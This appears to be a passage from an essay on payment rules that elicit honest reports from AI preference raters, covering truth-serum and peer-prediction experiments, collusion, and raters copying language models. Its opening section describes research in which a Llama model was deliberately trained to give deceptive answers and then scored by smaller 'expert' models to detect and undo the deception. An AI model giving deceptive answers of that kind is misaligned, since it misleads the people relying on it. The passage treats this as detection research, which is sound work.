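Language models can be scored in a similar way without anyone asking them for a forecast. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question and use a separate model, called the expert, to make the predictions. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without seeing anyone else's answer and then after seeing another model's. The model whose answer the expert saw earns

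$$\ln P(\text{peer's answer} \mid \text{own answer}) - \ln P(\text{peer's answer})$$

averaged over peers and experts. If an answer raises the expert's probability for a peer's answer from 20% to 30%, it earns $\ln 1.5$, the same 0.41 as in the earlier example. The expert also sees three previous questions with answers from both models, so it can pick up how each one tends to respond.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models share a prior, and that no equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pools of models and experts are large and varied enough. The proofs don't cover collusion.

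They tested the score on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false but convincing answers. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, without using the correct answers. Even with an expert of only 135 million parameters, this training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model that rated the answers directly.

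Smaller experts often detected deception better than larger ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored deceptive answers from the same model on 78.5% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert, the figure was 44.3%, worse than chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer by itself, so it relies heavily on the other model's answer and a misleading one hurts it more. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert still gave the honest answer the higher score 74.1% of the time when scoring answers from the same kind of model.

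The method is much less reliable outside technical subjects. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive models also scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group, although the method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert. The weak results outside technical subjects are a serious concern for using the score on preference data, which contain many questions on which people disagree for good reasons.

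Several parts of the design don't transfer to paid people. The participants in the training experiment were copies of one model, so a shared prior is much more plausible for them than for human raters. Their answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included their reasoning, which gave the expert far more to learn from than a click on A or B would. A company could ask raters for written explanations, as Lu and colleagues' method does, but writing them would take raters much more time.

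Training a model also differs from paying a rater. DPO directly changes a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the model doesn't need to understand the scoring rule. A rater has to notice that honest answers earn more, and may have only a few noisy payments to learn from. The score also measures how informative an answer is, so a company couldn't use it to find out whether a rater was 75% or 95% sure.

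Models can also answer the same question repeatedly without remembering their previous answers. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, uses this to remove the need for peers. The method runs a model twice on the same task and pays −1 if the answers don't match. If they match, it runs the model on new tasks until the original answer comes up again, and pays the number of runs minus one. With the High/Low frequencies from before, a High takes 1.25 runs on average to come up again and a Low takes 5, so matching Lows earn more than matching Highs. An honest model would earn 0.25 on average, and one that always said High would earn nothing.

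A person who sees the same pair twice may remember their first choice and repeat it, whether or not they read the answers carefully. The proof wouldn't apply, because it requires the two judgements to be independent given the task. Longer gaps between repeats would help, but raters could still earn the reward by following a simple habit, as they could with any bonus for consistency.

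## Experiments with paid participants

A payment rule can make raters more honest only if they notice that honest answers earn more. Few people could work this out from the formula for the Bayesian Truth Serum, so experimenters usually leave the formula out and tell participants that honest answers score higher. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. The announcement might work just as well if the experimenter then paid people at random, so these trials can't show whether the rule itself affects honesty. A few experiments can, because they either show participants their scores without explanation or fully explain a simpler rule.

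### Telling people that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken. In the first experiment, 133 people in university laboratories said whether they recognised each of 72 items and estimated how many others would. Weaver and Prelec told one group that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, and that the top-scoring third would earn $25 each. They asked the comparison group to be honest and gave a random third $25 each. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

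In the second experiment, 117 students answered a similar questionnaire online. The truth-serum group earned 1.5 times their information score, in dollars, and saw the payment after each item. The comparison group earned a flat 25 cents per item, and the bonus for claiming to recognise an item was also 25 cents.

| Invented items that people claimed to recognise | First experiment | Second experiment |
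|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 20% | 24% |
| Ordinary pay, plus a bonus for each item recognised | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum, plus the bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum cancelled almost all of the effect of the bonus. Both truth-serum groups recognised about as many real items as people on ordinary pay, so they hadn't just become reluctant to say yes. In the first experiment they spent almost a minute longer on a questionnaire that took the others six and a half minutes, which suggests some of the improvement came from taking more care.

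A signed promise to tell the truth seems to be a poor substitute for the truth serum. In a further experiment, all 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the truth-serum group.

The announcement may also make hypothetical valuations more realistic. Weaver and Prelec had groups vote on whether every participant should give $4 to a US arts agency. In the binding vote 44% voted yes, compared with 76% in a hypothetical vote and 47% in a hypothetical vote with the truth-serum announcement. But only 114 people took part across four groups, and a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect. Lehmann reports that 40% of their participants voted yes in a real vote, 81% in a hypothetical one and 66% in a hypothetical one after the announcement.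 Warning people about the bias beforehand worked as well as the announcement, so a company that collects dollar valuations could try a warning first.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used much larger samples and a task whose honest answers follow a known distribution. Workers on Mechanical Turk flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. In a comparison group of 2,032 people, 43% of the reported flips were tails. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm from MIT would score their truthfulness and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus, and 47% of their reported flips were tails. If people lied only in the profitable direction, the comparison group misreported 14% of their tails and the bonus group misreported 6%.

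That is a clear improvement, but the theory behind the truth serum can't explain it. The rule relies on people treating their own answers as evidence about others' answers, and one person's coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's. The announcement must have caused most of the improvement. The extra money may have helped too, since Frank and colleagues describe the 50-cent bonus only for the truth-serum group. In a second experiment, with dice and roughly 1,000 people in each of three groups, the announcement again made reports more honest. Showing people live scores next to each option did not significantly improve honesty further.

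Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to separate the announcement from the extra money and from the task of predicting other people's answers. They registered their analysis before collecting any data, then asked 706 people on Prolific how far they agreed with seven philosophical statements, on topics such as torture and determinism. An earlier study had found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of the seven. There were four groups:

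- The control group received ordinary pay and made predictions only after answering everything.
- The truth-serum group read the usual announcement, made predictions alongside their answers and could earn a £1 bonus.
- The third group could earn the same bonus for the "quality" of their answers.
- The fourth group made predictions alongside their answers but had no bonus.

The truth-serum group didn't differ significantly from the control group on any of the seven statements, although one result narrowly missed the threshold. The average difference was 0.087 on the Cramér's V scale, where 0 means identical answers and 0.1 is conventionally small. The study was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.1, so a smaller one could still exist. In an analysis Schoenegger and Verheyen hadn't planned, the group that only made predictions differed from the control group on one statement. This is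 weak evidence that thinking about other people's answers can change one's own.

These results may not conflict. People have money or pride to gain from claiming to know an invented term or reporting an extra head in a series of coin flips. Someone judging whether determinism is true has little reason to lie, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. Preference raters who use a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" probably have little reason to lie either, and are more tempted to save effort than to deceive.

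The best hint about saving effort comes from a survey by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, which Lehmann summarises. The truth-serum announcement made no difference to answers about health and well-being. But when the researchers pre-selected an answer, people who had read the announcement kept it slightly less often. An employer might hope that the announcement would also make annotators slightly less likely to leave a confidence slider at its starting value of 50%.

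### Whether the payment itself matters

Weaver and Prelec also paid 27 people by truth-serum scores without mentioning honesty. The instructions said only that earnings would depend on their own responses and those of earlier participants. People saw the payments after each item, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the questionnaire went on. In the last quarter, they claimed significantly fewer than the flat-pay group from the second experiment, and about as few as the group that had read the announcement.

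This is the best evidence that truth-serum payments can work without an announcement, but 27 people is a very small sample. The payments also came from a fixed table of earlier scores, in which claiming an invented item usually lost money, so participants only had to learn not to claim unfamiliar names. Payments to preference raters would depend on what their peers reported about each pair, and would probably show no such obvious pattern.

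In the second experiment, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items among people who earned a bonus for each item they claimed, which suggests that they learned from seeing payments. The truth-serum group without that bonus showed no trend, perhaps because they had believed the announcement from the start.

Researchers can test the payment itself more directly if the rule is simple enough to explain. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) designed such a rule for yes-or-no questions in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*. The researchers announce what share of people they expect to say yes. Anyone who says yes earns the actual share minus the expected share, multiplied by a stake, and anyone who says no earns the negative of that amount. With a $10 stake, if the expected share is 50% and 60% of people say yes, each yes earns $1 and each no loses $1. People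 who have a reason to say yes should expect more yeses than the announced share, so they should expect to earn more by answering honestly. If everyone gives the same answer, the researchers cancel the bets.

In the first experiment, participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the right one. Before guessing, they could do a separate, unpaid task to see a marble from the right box. They read exactly how the payments worked, and Lehmann notes that nobody told them honesty was best. People did the extra task about 23 percentage points more often when they were paid for correct guesses than when they received flat pay. Peer betting, which doesn't use the right answer, produced nearly two-thirds of that increase. In the second experiment, a health survey during the pandemic, more people admitted to breaking guidelines under peer betting than under flat pay.

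The marble experiment is encouraging for employers who worry mainly about laziness. Peer betting would also suit simple comparisons between two chatbot answers. The company would randomly label the answers A and B, so that the expected share choosing A is 50%, and raters would bet on whether most others will agree with them. But the company would learn from the bet only which answer a rater prefers, and a rater who knows they are in the minority would still earn more by lying.

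Simple rules can also be easier to exploit. When Gao and colleagues (2014) showed workers every possible payment from a peer-prediction rule, the workers learned to coordinate on dishonest reports.

### Comparing payment rules on the same task

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared many financial and social incentives for Mechanical Turk workers who classified the content of a website. The truth-serum announcement and a scheme that punished disagreement with other workers produced the most accurate answers. According to Lehmann, the announcement did better than proper scoring. Shaw and colleagues concluded that workers had thought about how others would respond and so judged more objectively. If so, asking raters to consider how others would see an answer might achieve some of the same benefit under flat pay.

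*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) reused the same truth-serum text and got the opposite result. Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that such images contained 60 of these objects on average, and others read that the average was 34. Each payment scheme had about 100 tasks per condition before the researchers removed workers who had already seen the image. The table shows how far the average count was from 34.

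| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

The Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for a match on a rarer report, did best when the hint was misleading. The researchers simplified it to a bonus of 1 cent for matching another worker near the hinted number and 6 cents for matching anywhere else, so workers could easily see that repeating the hint wouldn't pay well. The Bayesian Truth Serum confused people. The share who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who found the instructions clear fell from 95% to 78%.

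The advantage of the Peer Truth Serum is less certain than the table suggests. With the misleading hint, its difference from the flat 5 cents was statistically significant, but its difference from simple matching fell just short of significance. Workers paid a flat 1 cent were also closer to the truth than those paid for matching, although their pay didn't depend on accuracy. The researchers ran the schemes at different times instead of randomly assigning workers to them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. High and low counts also cancel out in an average, so a small error in the average doesn't show that individual workers counted well.

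The idea could still be useful for preference data. If raters tend to favour longer answers, a company could pay them more for agreeing on the shorter one. But it would have to know the size of the bias, because if it overcorrected, raters would earn more by favouring shorter answers regardless of quality.

### Paying for forecasts

Forecasting experiments are closer to graded confidence, because participants usually report probabilities. Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and colleagues, who gave 1,284 people on Prolific ten forecasting tasks. One group received flat pay, the second earned more for accuracy, and the third earned more for predicting what a separate group of highly skilled forecasters would say. The researchers used examples to explain the general idea of each payment. Both incentive groups were significantly more accurate than the flat-pay group. Paying people to predict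 the skilled forecasters' answers was slightly less effective than paying for accuracy, but the difference was not significant. The two incentive groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

This is probably the most promising result for an employer who wants probabilities. But it tests reciprocal scoring only loosely, since the target was a group of experts paid for accuracy. Participants who trusted the experts had good reason to look for the truth. In reciprocal scoring, participants normally predict a group no better informed than themselves, and they might have worked less hard at that. The trial better supports scoring ordinary raters against a small panel of specialists whom the company pays separately to work carefully.

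Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested payments with ordinary participants. Over seven days, 891 Mechanical Turk workers forecast 18 events, including whether Bitcoin would rise above $6,500 and others in sport, politics and entertainment, and could revise their forecasts at any time. An interactive tutorial showed them how changing a forecast would change their bonus, but not the formula. The workers were split into four groups with the same expected pay.

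| Payment | Average final score | Score of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score once the outcome was known | 0.725 | 0.872 |
| Daily correlated-agreement payments | 0.720 | 0.834 |
| Brier score, plus a daily rank based on agreement | 0.726 | 0.891 |
| Half Brier score, half daily agreement payments | 0.717 | 0.851 |

Workers who received daily agreement payments returned more often and revised their forecasts more than those paid only by Brier score, but the groups' average scores did not differ significantly. For some kinds of question and some ways of combining forecasts, both groups without agreement payments did significantly better. Mandal and colleagues suggest that daily payments encouraged unnecessary changes on easy questions. A company that judged a payment scheme by how active its raters were could therefore choose one that doesn't make them more accurate.

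The individual forecasts were also poor. Someone who entered 50% for every event would have scored 0.75, more than the average in any group, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people with real knowledge would respond. Combining forecasts from the most active workers, with a formula that pushed the result away from 50%, produced much better scores. The agreement payments depended only on which of ten bands each forecast fell into, so they gave workers no reason to choose one number over another within a band.

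Paying for accuracy may not improve reported probabilities much either. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized scoring rule and a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure with simply asking people online for their beliefs. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, the rules' theoretical advantages didn't always produce better data. Danz and colleagues similarly found that showing people the exact incentives can make their reports worse.

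### How much the evidence says about preference raters

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules for questions without a known answer and describes the evidence that they make people more truthful as "limited and generally weak". Lehmann advises against using them in science, policy or business yet, and argues that a new rule should have to work better than simply asking people, which is what an employer would otherwise do. By that standard, the experiments provide some support for announcements, peer betting and expert targets, but most of the other rules have no convincing trial to support them.

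Many researchers have tested a payment rule only by applying it to answers that people had already given, as Chen and colleagues did with sushi rankings. Lehmann calls such tests fruitless, because the purpose of the payment is to change what people report. That seems too harsh, because a company would know that the rule was unsuitable if existing answers earned less than random ones.

Researchers also often give a prize to the top third of scorers, as in the first recognition experiment, the coin flips and the philosophy survey. That can give even participants who understand the payments a reason to gamble on a rare answer, so these trials didn't quite offer the payments that theorists had proved reward honesty.

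The tasks also differ greatly from judging chatbot answers. Recognising a name takes a few seconds, while comparing two long answers to a medical question can take several minutes and some research. Most participants took part once, for a small sum, whereas professional raters may receive thousands of payments and discuss them with colleagues. An announcement that works for ten minutes could lose its effect if raters later find that honest answers don't earn more. Mild exaggeration also matters more in preference data, because a model trained on the reports may treat 75% and 90% very differently.

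No published trial appears to have paid people for graded confidence on pairs of language-model answers and compared the results with ordinary pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues paid only for choosing the right answer, and Whitfill and Slocum collected graded valuations without comparing payment schemes.

A company could run the missing trial without deceiving anyone. It would score raters on a random sample of factual comparisons that specialists had settled, and pay two groups by Brier score. Both groups would read the same true statement that accurate probabilities earn the most on average, but the maximum bonus per question would be 5 cents for one group and $5 for the other. The company would adjust the base wage to equalize total pay. If only the statement mattered, the two groups should report equally well. A third group, with flat pay and no such statement, would show whether either bonus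 worked better than simply asking. The trial would need to run for months, since raters might start to misreport as they learned from their payments, as people did in Danz and colleagues' experiment.

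## Collusion among raters and the use of language models

Raters who work on the same project for months learn from each other as well as from their payments. Peer payments give them a reason to coordinate, because uninformative equilibria always exist and often pay more than honesty. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find these equilibria when they can't talk to each other. They recruited over 3,000 Mechanical Turk workers, about 2,000 of whom played in the main experiment.

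### A game with two kinds of sweets

Players imagined trick-or-treating at a house that gave each of them one sweet. Half of all houses gave out M&M's 20% of the time, and the other half did so 70% of the time. The rest of the sweets were gummy bears. Players knew these figures but not which type of house they were visiting. Each player then told a clown which sweet they had received. The clown couldn't see the sweets and paid players by comparing their claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet.

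In the first of five treatments, the clown compared each player's claim with that of one other player in a group of three:

| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| **Player claims M&M's** | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| **Player claims gummy bears** | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player who received M&M's expects 92 cents from saying so and 67 cents from lying. For a player who received gummy bears, the figures are 90 and 57 cents. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which players earn 91 cents on average. But they earn $1.20 each if they all claim gummy bears every time, and $1.50 each if they all claim M&M's every time.

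In each game, the same three people played 20 rounds together and saw a summary of each other's past claims. At the start, all three players always claimed M&M's in 8% of games. By the end, they did so in about 46%, and players had settled on honesty in only 5%. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so.

The other treatments changed the payments:

| Treatment | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty | Players honest throughout |
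|---|---|---|---|
| Original payments | About 46%, on M&M's | 5% | About 15% |
| Both unanimous claims pay $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | Under 4% | Not reported |
| Four players, and unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | Under 5% | None | 20% |
| Four players, and unanimous claims pay 15 cents against 50 for honesty | Under 2% | None | 16% |
| Flat 90 cents per round, playing alone | – | – | Two thirds |

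The third and fourth treatments mostly stopped players from settling on fixed claims, but they didn't make the players honest. In the third, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out what else to do with a complicated payment table. In the fourth, 26% of players were always claiming M&M's by the end. If all four players did this, they earned 15 cents each, but a player who claimed M&M's along with exactly two of the other three earned $1.50. Average pay was 57 cents, more than the 50 cents that honesty would have earned.

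Players on flat pay had no financial reason to be honest, but most of them were. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest option, since a player with nothing to gain has no reason to look for another strategy. A payment table gives people a reason to look for one. However, flat-pay players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

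### How far this applies to preference raters

Kong and colleagues rightly object that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium. Flat pay works well when a task takes so little effort, so peer payments in this game had little room to improve the reports and much more room to make them worse. Comparing two long answers is hard work, and raters on flat pay may not do it. In the marble experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, where finding out more took effort, a peer payment led people to put in more effort. A real employer would also tell raters that honest reports earn more, and such announcements have often changed what people report.

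But the effort of being honest also makes collusion more attractive. If being honest took 10 cents' worth of work per round, the advantage of always claiming M&M's would grow from 59 cents to 69. The effect of an announcement may also fade once raters notice that they earn more by ignoring it.

A bigger difference is that the players could see past claims, which let them coordinate without talking. A company wouldn't normally show raters what their peers chose. Still, people may not need much help to coordinate. In the second treatment, where both unanimous claims paid the same, nearly all the honest players who switched to a fixed claim chose gummy bears. Some players explained afterwards that they had coordinated on gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets.

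The experiment also based each payment on a single item. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which uses several items, would give players nothing for always making the same claim, and with these sweets it would pay honest players about 12 cents per dollar at stake. So the results are strong evidence against showing raters a table that rewards matching, and weaker evidence against payments that use several items. But the third and fourth treatments suggest that raters don't automatically become honest when collusion stops paying.

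### Making collusion harder

As a defence against collusion, Gao and colleagues propose that future experiments match raters at random from a large pool and change the matches often. In a pool of hundreds, a rater can't see the others respond to a change of strategy, as they could in a group of three. Random matching does little against raters who talk to each other, and Mechanical Turk workers share advice on several forums, which the researchers monitored during the experiment. If someone posted "always pick the first answer", raters could follow the advice whoever their peers were. They could also share the answers to gold questions, so a company has to replace these questions regularly.

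In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) make unanimous reports less profitable by comparing each rater with several others. In their example, customers review a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers, bad ones satisfy 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. If the company compares each review with one other and pays $1.54 when both are positive and $2.62 when both are negative, honest customers earn $1.40 on average. A customer who lies when the others are honest loses about a dollar on average. But if all customers write negative reviews, each earns $2.62. Changing the two amounts can't solve this, because honest customers sometimes earn the smaller amount or nothing, so their average is always below the larger amount.

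With four customers, the company can pay the most when all but one of the other reviews agree with the customer's own:

| | No other review is positive | One is positive | Two are positive | All three are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer writes a negative review** | 0 | $12.37 | 0 | A token amount |
| **Customer writes a positive review** | A token amount | 0 | $6.29 | 0 |

Honest customers sometimes disagree, so the scheme now pays nothing when all the reviews are the same. Anyone who breaks away from a unanimous group earns the token amount, so unanimity is no longer an equilibrium. Honest customers earn $1.82 on average, but a satisfied customer gets the $6.29 only 24% of the time. A cheaper version keeps the unanimous equilibria, but they pay slightly less than the $1.30 that honest customers earn on average under that version.

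These payments require at least four raters. The company has to reward positive reviews in one situation and negative reviews in another, and the other raters' reviews can't be unanimous in either. With only three raters, the two other reviews can be mixed in just one way, whereas a fourth rater makes two mixes possible.

Jurca and Faltings also prove that no such payments can rule out every uninformative equilibrium if raters can agree on different roles in advance. In the third treatment with sweets, for example, three players could always claim M&M's while the fourth always claimed gummy bears. The company can make sure that one of the colluders would earn more if everyone were honest, which may be enough to break up the group if its members can't share their pay. If all the raters collude and can share their pay, no payment works.

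Collusion is harder to prevent when raters discuss an item after seeing it. A rater who already knows what the others will report earns the most from the same report whether they saw good work or bad, so no payment can make honesty strictly better in both cases. For preference raters, a group chat about items they are currently rating is therefore more damaging than one about general strategy.

The most encouraging result is that a version of the payment leaves honesty as the only equilibrium if at least one of the four raters reports honestly and the others can't share their pay. The company needs to know how often raters see each signal, as it does for Miller and colleagues' rule. Gao and colleagues took the payments in their experiment from this family, and no games in the third and fourth treatments were honest. This is direct evidence that removing a bad equilibrium in theory may not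 be enough.

### Checking some answers against a trusted report

Raters can also coordinate on something visible in the items, such as length in the earlier example. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this problem is general. It models students who grade each other's essays and can either read carefully or just glance. Glancing takes no effort and gives everyone the same impression.

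A payment rule that works without prior knowledge of the signals can't distinguish which impression students are reporting. If their quick impressions happen to follow the same statistical pattern as their careful ones, the quick ones earn the same pay for less effort, so all the students are better off using them. No such rule can therefore guarantee that careful honesty is the best-paid behaviour.

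The solution is to compare some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, who can make mistakes as long as they aren't biased. The company could pay a fixed amount for the reports it doesn't check, or use peer prediction to set the payment. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction can require more checks than a fixed payment, even though it gives raters an incentive on every item.

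Suppose that reading carefully takes 10 cents' worth of effort, and that a checked report earns 50 cents more on average if the rater read carefully than if they judged by length. If unchecked reports earn fixed pay, the company needs to check 20% of reports, because 20% of 50 cents covers the 10 cents of effort. Careful reading is then worthwhile whatever the other raters do.

If the company instead uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for unchecked reports, with a dollar at stake, raters earn 50 cents when they all go by length and 8 cents when they all judge quality honestly, as in the earlier example. The company would have to check about 57% of reports before raters were better off all being careful, because the checks have to outweigh the extra money that peer prediction pays them for going by length.

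Peer prediction helps if the other raters are already careful, and checking about 5% of reports is then enough to keep one more rater careful. Whether a company should use it therefore depends on whether it worries more about one rater slacking or about all of them slacking in the same way.

The theorem applies when raters would earn more by reporting the shared quick impression than by reporting honestly, if they did not mind the effort and the company checked nothing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that, under fairly natural conditions, this holds for every payment rule they know of that works without prior knowledge, including correlated agreement and the robust Bayesian Truth Serum.

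### Replies to the argument for checks alone

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that the argument relies on restrictive assumptions. One is that the reward for a checked report is fixed. A company could double the reward and check half as often, which in the example would cut the checking rate from 20% to 10%. So the number of checks shouldn't be treated as the only cost, but this hardly favours peer prediction, since it makes the simpler scheme more practical too. Xu and colleagues also point out that the argument covers only payments that add up item by item. Paying raters by how their scores rank can motivate effort at a lower cost, although it can also tempt them to gamble.

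Xu and colleagues' most important reply is that lazy raters may not all share the same impression. They simulated 50 raters who judged 50 items each, with five raters per item. The less effort these raters made, the more often they answered at random, independently of each other. Xu and colleagues then calculated what share of items a company would have to check against the truth to motivate raters as well as comparing them with their peers did. At a moderate level of effort, simple matching was as good as checking over 60% of items, and correlated agreement was slightly worse than checking 50%. At low effort these percentages were much smaller, because the raters were being compared with peers who were mostly guessing.

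The simulation assumed that raters honestly report whatever they see, so it tests effort but not collusion. Xu and colleagues accept that the original criticism could be very strong wherever raters share a signal that takes little effort to observe. They give the example of a rater who finds it easier to judge how authoritative a chatbot's answer sounds than whether it is true. This is the usual situation in preference rating, so the case for checks with fixed pay remains stronger there.

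Some schemes get more out of a few checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe one by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and each lower layer earns its reward by agreeing with the one above. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough reason to be careful, but students need to know which layer they are in. Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying careful raters to also predict what quick raters will say. This only works if careful raters can also see the signal that quick raters use.

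### Raters who ask a language model

A language model's verdict is a much more useful low-effort signal than length, and raters can share it without communicating. Two raters who paste the same comparison into similar models will usually agree without judging it themselves. The company then pays a person for a judgement it could have bought from a model for much less.

It is hard to say how often preference raters use language models. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise text. The rate among preference raters in 2026 could be well above or below that. Models have improved enormously since 2023, and a summary takes much more typing than a choice between A and B. A choice also contains no prose for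 a detector to analyse, which makes its source harder to identify.

Checks against a trusted report only partly solve the problem. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown observe that if raters could get a perfectly accurate signal with little effort, no amount of checking would make them do the work themselves, and an employer wouldn't want them to. For many factual comparisons, a company should probably just use a language model. It has more reason to object to raters copying a model's answers when it wants to know what people prefer, because those answers would reflect the model's preferences instead.

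### Paying only for what the model didn't already say

Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement so that copying a model no longer pays. The company first asks a language model to judge the items itself. It then compares raters' reports only across items on which the model gave the same answer. For reports $a$ and $b$ and a model answer $z$, it calculates

$$\Delta_{a,b,z} = P(a,b \mid z) - P(a \mid z)\,P(b \mid z)$$

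As in the original mechanism, the pair counts as a match, $T(a,b,z) = 1$, if $\Delta_{a,b,z}$ is positive, and otherwise $T(a,b,z) = 0$. If a rater reports $a$ on an item, a peer reports $b$ on the same item, and the peer reports $b'$ on another item with the same model answer, the rater's score is

$$T(a,b,z) - T(a,b',z)$$

averaged over many such items.

For example, suppose the model chooses A on half of all comparisons. When it does, two careful raters both choose A 58% of the time, both choose B 18% of the time, and disagree the other 24%. When the model chooses B, the figures are reversed. Raters who copy the model always get the same verdict as the company. In cents per dollar at stake, they would earn:

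| | Both raters judge carefully | Both raters copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlated agreement | 26 | 50 |
| Conditioned on the model's answer | 18 | 0 |

Raters who copy the model agree on every shared item, but they also agree on every other item where the model gave the same answer, so the reward and the penalty cancel out. Careful raters still earn something because they sometimes both notice a reason to disagree with the model. They earn less than before because the company no longer pays for agreement that could have been predicted from the model's answer. They would earn nothing if they always agreed with the model.

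In practice, a model may give different verdicts on the same item, and raters may use a different model from the company's, so some agreement between raters who copy a model's answers will remain. Zhang, Pang and colleagues need two strong assumptions to guarantee that honesty pays at least approximately as well as any other strategy. The first is that once the company knows its own model's answer, a rater's copied answer reveals almost nothing more about the right answer. The second is that copied answers are almost unrelated to each other, given the right answer and the answer from the company's model.

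A weaker condition is enough if raters use only what the paper calls naive strategies, judging some items carefully and copying the model or guessing on the rest. The condition is that, after the company accounts for its model's answer, two careful raters still agree more than two copiers do, and more than a copier and a careful rater do. This doesn't cover a rater who judges every item and then combines that judgment with the model's answer, for example by answering "yes" if either is "yes". Both guarantees also treat items as interchangeable and assume that raters are alike, which is doubtful when people have different values.

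### What the method detected

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested these assumptions on two datasets of subjective judgements. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale that included a tie. Five models generated the machine answers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral. Each model judged every item three times, so that two runs could represent cheating raters and the third could represent the company's own copy.

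The strong assumptions failed because two runs of the same model were still related after the researchers accounted for a third run. The weaker condition held in almost every case, provided the company used the same model as the cheaters. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two GPT-4 runs scored 0.256 on the paper's measure of remaining agreement, compared with 0.225 for two people. If every rater copied GPT-4 on that data, they would earn more than if everyone were honest, even under the new payment.

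The researchers then replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a model, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common answer. For the preference data, the table shows the probability that a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, and a value of 0.50 is no better than chance. The third method, expectation-maximisation, estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together.

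| Model that cheaters copied | Simple matching | Correlated agreement | Expectation-maximisation | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

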